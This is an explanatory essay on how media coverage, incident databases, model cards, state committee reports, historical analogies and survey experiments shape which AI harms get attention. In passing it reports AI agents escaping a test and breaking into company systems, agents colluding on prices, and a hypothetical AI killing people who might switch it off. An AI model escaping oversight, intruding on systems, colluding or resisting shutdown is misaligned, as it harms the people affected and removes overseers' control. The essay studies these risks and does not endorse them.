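The model made many mistakes. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand and compared the model's answers with their own. The model's F1 score averaged 0.60 across the categories, where 1 is a perfect score. F1 combines recall (the share of true cases the model finds) with precision (the share of its picks that are correct).

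The model did better on existential risks. It found about 36 of the 38 summaries that the researchers had labelled existential (a recall of 0.95), but wrongly added about 12 others (a precision of 0.75). If it made errors at the same rate in the whole collection, the true share of articles would be nearer 6% than 7%. It was worst at recognising statements that described no harm, identifying only about five of the 97 that the researchers found. It put nearly all the rest into some category of harm, which probably inflated most of the figures in the table.

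The printed instructions for the model also give the wrong definition for "existential threats", one about unequal access to AI that belongs to another category. The model still found nearly all the existential cases, so it probably relied on the category's name rather than the definition.

The table leaves out six categories, including technical failures, invented information and concentrated power, because the model missed too many cases of each. The ranking therefore can't show whether newspapers wrote more about faulty software than about extinction. The search terms may also have favoured some harms, because they included "deepfake", "autonomous weapon" and "predictive policing" but nothing equivalent for extinction or electricity use. This probably made little difference, since most articles on those subjects would also contain "artificial intelligence".

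### The published version

The peer-reviewed version, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, uses a smaller sample and a different harm taxonomy. The sample has 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, over the same period. The taxonomy has seven broad categories and comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. The model's average F1 score was much higher, at 0.90, though the researchers tested its sorting on only 300 summaries.

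The extended version of *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) gives the number of articles in each country. When these counts are added together, socioeconomic and environmental harms appear in the most articles (36.1%), followed by malicious use of AI (33.1%), discrimination and toxic content (20.1%), failures and limitations of AI systems (19.1%), misinformation (19.0%), privacy and security (14.9%), and overreliance or loss of human agency (9.3%).

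These figures are better for a general ranking than the preprint's, because the model made fewer errors. They can't replace the preprint's 7.24% for existential risks or 1.86% for environmental ones, because the new taxonomy groups AI that pursues its own goals with software that breaks down, and the electricity used by data centres with job losses.

Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in about 45% of the South African articles but only 25% of the Israeli ones. In the United States, coverage also varied with the political leaning of the outlet, which the researchers classified using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from the most right-leaning outlets, the highest share of any group. These outlets also had the lowest share for socioeconomic and environmental harms, at 25.7%, compared with 40.2% for outlets slightly right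 of centre.

Two outlets could also report opposite harms in the same category. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had shown America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because facial recognition software had matched her to a carjacking suspect. On AI safety, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning ones on chatbots with weak safeguards. American journalists have presumably seen the same films, so these differences need another explanation, such as what editors and their readers already care about.

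Neither study measures how important a harm is, or how important a newspaper considered it. An article that mentions extinction in its last paragraph counts as much as one with extinction in the headline, regardless of how many people read each. The counts also don't show why some harms appear more often than others. Job losses might appear often because they are easy to picture, because readers worry about their own wages, or because companies keep announcing layoffs. To test whether vividness matters, researchers could ask people to rate how easy AI incidents are to picture, then check whether the vivid ones got more coverage than others that injured as many people or cost as much money.

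### Incident records and the news behind them

Incident databases list cases in which AI has caused harm, but the two best-known ones rely on news reports, which limits their use as a check on the news. Contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then looks for AI incidents and hazards among these events. In the OECD's definitions, which The Living Library reproduces, an incident is an actual harm and a hazard is a potential one.

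On 5 December 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. One of the newest was a case of cheating with AI in South Korean high school exams, which had led to a police investigation. The case was easy to report because it had a date, a place and an official response. There are no such details to report when a teenager gradually stops learning to write because a chatbot does the homework, although weakened human skills and relationships were the most common worry in Pew's open-ended survey.

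Slow or widespread harms seldom enter incident records, partly because they have no clear date. Each victim may lose only a little, or may not know that software was involved, as with the job applicants pymetrics screened. When a harm has many causes, as with changes in wages or electricity prices, a reporter would also struggle to say which AI system was responsible.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues, drawing on earlier research, that harms to whole societies are less likely to reach the news because they take longer to develop and are harder to trace. Human extinction is missing from incident records because it hasn't happened. The OECD's hazard category can include some warning signs, such as an AI agent that escapes from a test without doing any damage. Still, anyone who judged AI only by its incidents would give too little weight to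 both extinction risk and many of the slow social harms that critics of extinction talk want people to notice.

Many sudden harms are missing too. The OECD's *AI Incidents* explains that the monitor starts from media reports because many other incidents never become public, and the OECD has called the reported ones "only the tip of the iceberg". The reported incidents are unlikely to be a representative sample, since a company can keep quiet about a faulty internal tool, while a deepfake of a politician seen by millions of people is already public.

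### Incident reports in 2025 and 2026

The two news studies end in October 2024, but the incident records continue. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reports that the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. The number would rise if AI systems became more dangerous, but also if more people used them or more journalists wrote about them. According to the OECD monitor's summary, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

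The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares grew, some declined, and others rose and fell intermittently. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) lists synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and fraud, and labour market disruption among the themes with growing coverage.

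The share of reports about a harm can fall even as their number grows. If reports about privacy rose from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 2,000 (invented figures), their number would grow by 50% but their share would fall from 10% to 7.5%. A reader who saw only the shares might think that journalists had lost interest in privacy.

Incident records usually miss gradual harms such as disruption of the labour market. Coverage of this disruption is growing nonetheless, perhaps because companies announce layoffs on particular days and give numbers. Workers whom employers never hire don't appear in any announcement.

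In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) notes that deepfake scams remained prominent in news reporting and therefore also in the incidents its editors added. It also describes a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents, some months before the disclosures of summer and autumn. That cluster may have grown both because more agents were in use and because more reporters were looking for cases.

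News counts and incident records aren't fully independent of each other. Allaham and colleagues took nine of the search terms for their published study from articles in the AI Incident Database, and many of those articles came from newspapers. If both sources show many deepfakes, the second adds less support than an independent record such as police fraud reports would.

### What developers, researchers and incident records list

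Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers warn about with those that researchers list and with recorded incidents. To find the developers' warnings, they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. A model card is a document that describes a model and, ideally, its risks. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. The remaining cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, and many of those mentions were copied from other cards.

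Rao and colleagues drew the researchers' view from 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository and took the incidents from the AI Incident Database, which held 869 in January 2025. GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. Rao and colleagues checked 50 of the developers' risks by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's sorting on 84% of them.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
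|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and system failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The first row combines two categories: discrimination and toxic content, with 44% of developers' mentions, and system failures, with 37%. The row's figure for researchers is 100% minus the other rows. Incidents of these kinds include a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear was a Barbie doll.

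Developers mostly described faults visible in their own tests, such as a model failing on texts longer than 128 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). The survey respondents showed a similar pattern when they recognised a chatbot's wrong answers more readily than the hidden causes. But each model card describes only one model, so a developer who doesn't mention mass unemployment on the card for a small translation program isn't neglecting that risk. Copying also meant that one developer's warning could be counted hundreds of times, so the percentages are a better measure of which warnings are common on the site than of what developers think about.

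Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. The gap on malicious use is large for developers, at 4% compared with 22% of incidents, but only five percentage points for researchers. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation were the most common kind of malicious use, at 15% of all incidents. The share of incidents involving malicious use also depends on how much reporters favor stories about deepfake scams.

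Researchers list socioeconomic and environmental harms far more often than the incident records do. Rao and colleagues don't regard this as a mistake, because they think the researchers are anticipating harms that take time to appear. That may be right, but the same argument would also justify attention to extinction. An AI pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1% of the incidents and less than 1% of the developers' mentions, but a low count is weak evidence against a harm that would happen suddenly and only once, just as it is against a slow one.

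Figures like these depend heavily on the unit that researchers count. In Rao and colleagues' comparison, 18% of the individual risks in the MIT repository are socioeconomic or environmental. In another study of a later version of the repository, 76% of the documents mention at least one such risk. A long document can mention every category once, so shares of documents tend to be much larger than shares of risks. Comparing the 76% with the 4% of incidents would make researchers seem far more preoccupied with these harms than they are.

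### Reports by US state committees

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined what American state governments discuss about AI. They found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 of those had published a report. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025. They recorded every risk each report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with 65 documents in the MIT repository.

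None of the 18 reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Among the research documents, 48% did.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
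| Greater inequality and worse employment | 41% | 44% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

(The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but the 16% in its table fits three reports out of 18.)

Chance can hardly explain why none of the 18 reports mentions the risk. If each report independently had a 48% chance of mentioning it, the probability that all 18 would omit it is 0.52^18, or less than 1 in 100,000. But the reports may well not be independent, because the committees could have copied one another or heard the same speakers, and that would make a shared omission more likely.

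The comparison is uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers wrote the documents in the repository to classify AI risks, so those documents are likely to include even remote risks. The state reports ranged from 5 to 100 pages and also had to cover benefits, schools, jobs and the use of AI in government. State officials can change how an agency buys software, but they have much less power over how a company trains its most advanced models. The officials may have left out loss of control because they thought it was someone else's responsibility.

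The committees' membership and sources may also have mattered. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Across the 18 reports, the committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and several hoped to attract AI businesses to their state. A committee with that aim has a reason to emphasize risks it can manage with training and better data.

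Availability could explain part of the pattern, since by 2024 there were many well-known cases of biased software and invented information but none of an AI takeover. But a takeover is also one of the easiest AI harms to imagine, and no committee mentioned it. Perhaps officials thought of it but left it out of a formal report for fear of ridicule. Only interviews or records of the committees' private discussions could show that, and Migineishvili and colleagues had neither.

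### The federal bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, describes three recent proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

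Liability for a model's unintended actions comes close to the risk that all 18 state committees left out. The sponsors set out to regulate the most advanced models, so their bills concentrate on what those models might do, whereas the committees considered everything from farming to traffic. A single member of Congress can also introduce a bill that few colleagues support, while a committee report usually needs some agreement. Because of these differences, the bills do not show that policymakers noticed the danger after the reports were written, although the incidents with AI agents in 2026 may have drawn their attention to it.

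A better test would be to compare each state committee's next report with its last one. If reports from shortly before the incidents still omitted loss of control and those from shortly after included it, the incidents would be a likely reason for the change. If the change began earlier, advances in AI or years of lobbying might explain it better.

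## Familiar precedents for AI harms, and harms that have none

The state reports don't mention an AI takeover, which suggests that a famous story is not enough to get a danger into an official document. But people do reason from stories, past events and older technologies, and the precedent they choose affects which harms they look for.

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon, a slave and a pollutant. Each draws attention to some problems and away from others. Someone who calls AI a "black box" stresses that nobody can explain its output, but may forget that people chose its data and its goal. Maas quotes the legal scholar Gregory Mandel, who names availability as one reason people see a new technology through frames they already have.

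### The Terminator films

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None was studying science or engineering. Fifty mentioned science fiction spontaneously, and when the interviewers asked them to describe a very bad future, many thought first of *Terminator*. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven brought it up anyway.

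The films make it easy to picture a machine with a will of its own, a sudden attack and a war, but harder to see how a machine could be dangerous without being hostile. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an extremely capable AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI doesn't hate people, but it kills them because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. The films are even less help in picturing harm from software that has no body and doesn't attack anyone, such as a program that screens job applicants.

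Knowing a story about AI from films doesn't make people believe it. Vicsek and Pinter asked students what futures they could imagine and, separately, which they expected. Most thought the films exaggerated but contained some truth, and they typically put the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may even dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot. Students in the later interviews, who had used ChatGPT and similar programs, relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. The sample was small and young, and the interviews ended more than a year before the 2026 incidents with AI agents, which may have made the films seem less far-fetched.

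### Nuclear weapons and pandemics

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement conveys the size of the danger by placing it next to two that readers already take seriously, but it doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction.

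*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. OpenAI's leaders had also proposed such an agency. Others have called for a government programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The nuclear comparison makes it easy to picture destruction on a global scale, rivalry between great powers, and treaties. It obscures the fact that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, developed mostly by private companies. Inspectors would also find AI harder to track than uranium. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission requires rare materials and complex facilities, while AI models spread cheaply once released.

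Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. Negotiators of an AI treaty can learn from that failure even if AI does not resemble nuclear weapons.

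People can use nuclear history to support opposite AI policies. Hiroshima may make them want a treaty, or the arms race may make them want to win a similar race in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians invoke a race with China to argue for light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Most of the researchers in Hatz's review reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has so many uses besides weapons.

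Comparing AI to a pandemic brings to mind a harm that starts small, copies itself rapidly, spreads worldwide and is best stopped early. In 2023 Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels loosely modelled on those that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. The comparison fails on motives, because a virus doesn't plan and nobody buys one. A person who pictures an outbreak may therefore overlook how many customers want AI and how much companies earn by spreading it. Pandemics also enter the debate as a harm that AI could cause. In one of Kasirzadeh's scenarios, small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

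### Social media and election interference

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said Congress had failed to "meet the moment" on social media and now had to do better on AI. The technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made a similar comparison that year, calling social media humanity's "first contact" with AI.

People who compare AI to social media can easily picture a fake video on the eve of an election, foreign operatives with thousands of false accounts, or a company that profits from keeping teenagers online. All of these involve content that an audience sees. The comparison is much less useful for imagining an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems, or a program that rejects applicants without publishing anything.

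The choice of precedent can also determine who pays for a harm. American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. The Institute for Law & AI review explains that if courts treat a chatbot like a search engine, its developer may get some of that protection. If they treat the chatbot's answers as the developer's own content, someone harmed by a false answer could have a much better case.

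### Earlier automation

The truck driver in the Fortune article feared losing his job to machines, which have taken over many trades before.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor model AI on electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because companies need time to find uses for an invention and reorganise around it. They also think people can stay in control of AI without drastic measures. This model makes layoffs, retraining and growing inequality easy to picture, but a sudden takeover doesn't fit it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

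*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the history of automation may be falsely reassuring. Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other work. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, there may be little work left for people to move into. People who trust the precedent and people who doubt it disagree about what AI will be able to do and how fast companies will adopt it, and neither question can be settled by how easily a precedent comes to mind.

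### Whether a comparison changes opinions

Comparisons may influence people less than those who argue over them assume. The Institute for Law & AI review cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read a passage describing crime as a "beast" and others read one describing it as a "virus". Readers of the "beast" version were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, but most readers of the "virus" version recommended it too.

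The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young ran a more direct test, which they describe in Good Authority. They surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", but using that name in the survey didn't increase opposition. Asking first which science-fiction films people had seen didn't increase it across the whole sample either. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, especially if the film questions came first. However, the researchers couldn't assign how much science fiction people had watched, so fans may have differed in other ways.

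Hou, Hao and colleagues (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026) gave 97 people three articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage that compared AI with the "immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The study was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

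No group read the same articles without the nuclear passage, so the experiment can't show what the comparison contributed. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which could explain part of that change. In the main experiment, another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI in either human or mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Long exposure could still matter, but the experiment took less than an hour and couldn't measure its effect.

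### Harms with no single event, culprit or victim

Some AI harms don't fit any familiar precedent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, describes a gradual loss of control in which no single agent causes a defining event.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over economies and governments if AI did most of the work. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers earn wages and decide what to buy, and a state that relies on their taxes has a reason to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, companies that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't, wages would shrink, and a state could rely on taxes from AI profits instead. The economy might grow throughout, so the usual statistics would look good. Society's dependence on human work is hard to notice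 because, as Kulveit and colleagues write, "we have never seen its absence". States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, though even they need human officials and soldiers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance and conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Still, Jedlička has a point, because they say much more about what would speed the process up than about what would slow it down. If people did resist, there would be strikes, bans and perhaps riots, which would give the harm the visible events it otherwise lacks.

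**Accumulating disruptions.** Kasirzadeh describes a series of smaller harms that weaken society until an otherwise manageable shock causes a collapse. In her scenario for 2040, AI has filled public debate with fakes, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem looks separate and has its own experts. If a collapse came, people would probably remember the final shock. To make the process easier to picture, Kasirzadeh borrows familiar images, including climate change, a "perfect storm" and a frog in slowly heated water. (Real frogs tend to jump out, which is roughly Jedlička's objection.)

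*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure between AI systems. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market, may collude. Each agent might pass every test on its own, so there is no obvious culprit to picture.

Experiments have now produced some of these failures. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group of users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The teams did worse in every setting. When the agents worked as personal assistants, the single agent fulfilled one kind of request about twice as often as the teams did. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that single agents scored 24 percentage points higher on safety than teams. The gap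 shrank to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the work, found the harm and tried to fix it. Much of the danger apparently arose because no agent in the team did this.

The American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is a partial precedent for the risks from interacting AI agents. Automated trading contributed to the crash, in which share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. To explain why these risks have been neglected, Hammond and colleagues point out that groups of advanced agents were still rare when they wrote, and that researchers hadn't yet made even single agents safe. They don't attribute the neglect to a lack of imagination.

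**Slow damage to skills and shared knowledge.** If students and employers expect AI to do a job soon, they have less reason to spend years learning or teaching it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this leaves fewer skilled people, which makes AI more necessary. The loss is hard to see because nobody can point to a skill that a person never acquired. Kasirzadeh describes similar damage to knowledge. As fake documents and recordings become impossible to tell from real ones, people lose their usual ways of checking what is true, even in messages from friends. Nerlich (2024) collects metaphors that help people picture this damage, such as the linguist Emily Bender's "oil spill". An oil spill has a ship, a date and dead birds, so the metaphor works partly by supplying an event that the harm lacks.

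**Possible suffering of AI systems.** *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) considers what would happen if AI systems became conscious and society wrongly believed they weren't. People could then make huge numbers of them suffer without realising it. The opposite mistake, protecting machines that feel nothing, could harm people and animals. No reliable test for consciousness in AI exists, and a chatbot trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any.

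Films such as *Blade Runner* have made AI suffering easy enough to imagine, but a real victim would be hard to recognise. Fernandez and colleagues give other reasons for the neglect: experts disagree about whether AI can be conscious, few lawmakers understand the subject, and other problems seem more urgent. Even PauseAI, which takes a grave view of AI risks, had put AI suffering last on its list.

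### Extinction in memory and in fiction

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. People on a flood plain can at least remember smaller floods, but an extinction would leave no survivors to describe it.

People have no memory of machines wiping out humanity, so the millions who can picture it seem to draw on fiction. Most films about the end of the world show a war or a disaster with survivors, because a story needs characters. *Terminator*, for example, has a human resistance. Viewers therefore get a vivid picture of fighting machines but hardly any of a world with nobody left in it.

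Films may also affect how easily people can imagine an AI harm, and memory may affect how likely they think it is. The Budapest students could describe a machine uprising in detail and still consider it unlikely, much as people in the causes-of-death studies gave little weight to examples from the media. Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against treating films as evidence about AI.

Quinnipiac's September poll is some evidence against his argument, because most Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival even though they had no past extinction to recall. However, people can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it probable, and the lack of any precedent might be a reason to give it a lower probability.

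### Dangers that won attention without a precedent

People can attend to dangers they have not seen before, and several groups have acted against a new danger in advance. However, historians mostly remember cases in which someone noticed the danger.

The physicist Leó Szilárd worried about atomic bombs years before anyone had built one, though he had a fictional precedent in H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about them, which he had read. He urged other physicists to keep their fission research secret and helped to alert President Roosevelt in 1939. According to a study that Hatz reviews, his efforts had limited or ambiguous success. The public knew almost nothing about the bomb, and officials were probably persuaded by the reputation of the scientists, including Albert Einstein, and by the fear that Germany would build one first.

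Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them on a large scale. The Institute for Law & AI review reports an argument that campaigners succeeded by stressing the gruesome injuries, as they did with landmines, but that this approach worked less well against "killer robots". People can imagine going blind without having seen it in fiction. Military value may explain the difference equally well, because armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much but expect autonomous weapons to be very useful.

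The ozone layer is a harder case for the availability account, because the damage was invisible and had no obvious victim. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most of those spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The mechanism was new to the public, but the spray can and the predicted result, more skin cancer, were familiar.

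The loss of human skills and relationships is the best example of an AI harm that worries people without being tied to a specific event, culprit or famous film. It was the most common worry in Pew's open-ended survey. Parents and teachers can watch children give their homework to a chatbot, but people have far fewer chances to see a state stop depending on its citizens or two companies' agents quietly agree on a price.

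## Experiments on whether one AI risk draws attention from others

People who worry about AI's present harms often argue that talk of extinction pushes those harms aside. Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, for Axios in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick accepted that people should worry about an apocalypse. But he said that if panic about AI turns into "it's going to kill us all", nobody will be able to talk about anything else, including how to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

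The science writer Philip Ball states his complaint in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), also thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse. Both were responding to the debate that began with the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

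The 2023 article in Noema gives the fullest argument for displacement, which has roughly four steps:

1. People and institutions can deal with only so many problems at once. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics cannot study every risk, and funders have to choose.
2. People take cues from one another about what matters, so public attention gathers on a few subjects.
3. Making extinction a global priority would use up some of this limited capacity.
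4. That capacity would otherwise have gone to present harms, such as biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers.

Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited, and the disagreement is mostly about which subjects lose attention when extinction risk gains it. Someone who spends ten minutes reading about rogue AI might otherwise have read about hiring software, or about something unrelated to AI, such as football. The Noema article lists climate change, nuclear war and migration among the subjects that could lose attention, and if the attention comes from those, AI's present harms may lose none. The article also concedes that talk of a rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' and the public's attention to AI safety.

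### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether narratives about existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

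One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

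Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways. They judged how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it ("capability"), whether the outcome would happen within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant it would be if it did ("impact"). Hoes and Gilardi added the last two questions after the first study because they realised the capability question might mix likelihood and impact.

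The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the displacement claim is right, the headlines should also have lowered the ratings for present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
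| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they were testing many hypotheses, which makes false alarms more likely.)

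Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the one in the first study is significant after the adjustment. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the threshold for significance. It deserves some weight because it is the only result that looks like distraction. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question in the larger third study, the rating rose slightly. In the second study, half the participants were British, and each person rated one present harm instead of all of them. Either difference might help explain the conflicting results.

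The lack of a significant effect also doesn't show that there was no effect. Judging from the unadjusted P values, the third study's results are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points in ratings of likelihood or impact on the ten-point scale. They make a large distraction effect unlikely in this setting but don't rule out a small one.

Participants in the third study rated present harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that people were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. But participants rated the two about equally on impact, which is surprising if they were imagining human extinction. A ten-point scale may not have let them show how much worse they thought extinction would be than job loss.

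### What five headlines can't show

The headlines changed people's views of extinction by only about a quarter of a point. Any resulting loss of attention to other harms would probably have been even smaller, and therefore hard to detect. Weeks of television interviews like those that followed Coxon's resignation might have a much larger effect.

An experiment whose control group reads nothing also fails to test one way distraction could work. Outside an experiment, a person who reads a story about extinction has often skipped another story, and an editor who prints it has left another out. The important comparison is therefore between people who read about extinction and people who read about present harms. Almost any worrying article about AI might raise concern about all its harms, but one on extinction might still raise concern about bias less than an article on bias would.

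Rating scales don't require people to choose between risks, either. The first two studies also asked people to rank the risks, which does require a choice, but the published effect sizes for distraction come from the ratings.

The data are from the first half of 2024, before AI agents had broken into any company's systems and before the warnings of September 2026. Participants at that time may have treated headlines about extinction as science fiction. A threat people find believable might distract them more from their other worries, or it might make them take all of AI's harms more seriously.

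Hoes stated her conclusion cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments also showed only that extinction headlines leave other worries intact. They didn't test whether talk of biased chatbots has drowned out warnings about extinction, as people who stress that risk sometimes complain.

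### Which messages make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know, as campaigners, which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They accept that AI could cause human extinction. They work for the communications agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI.

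In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

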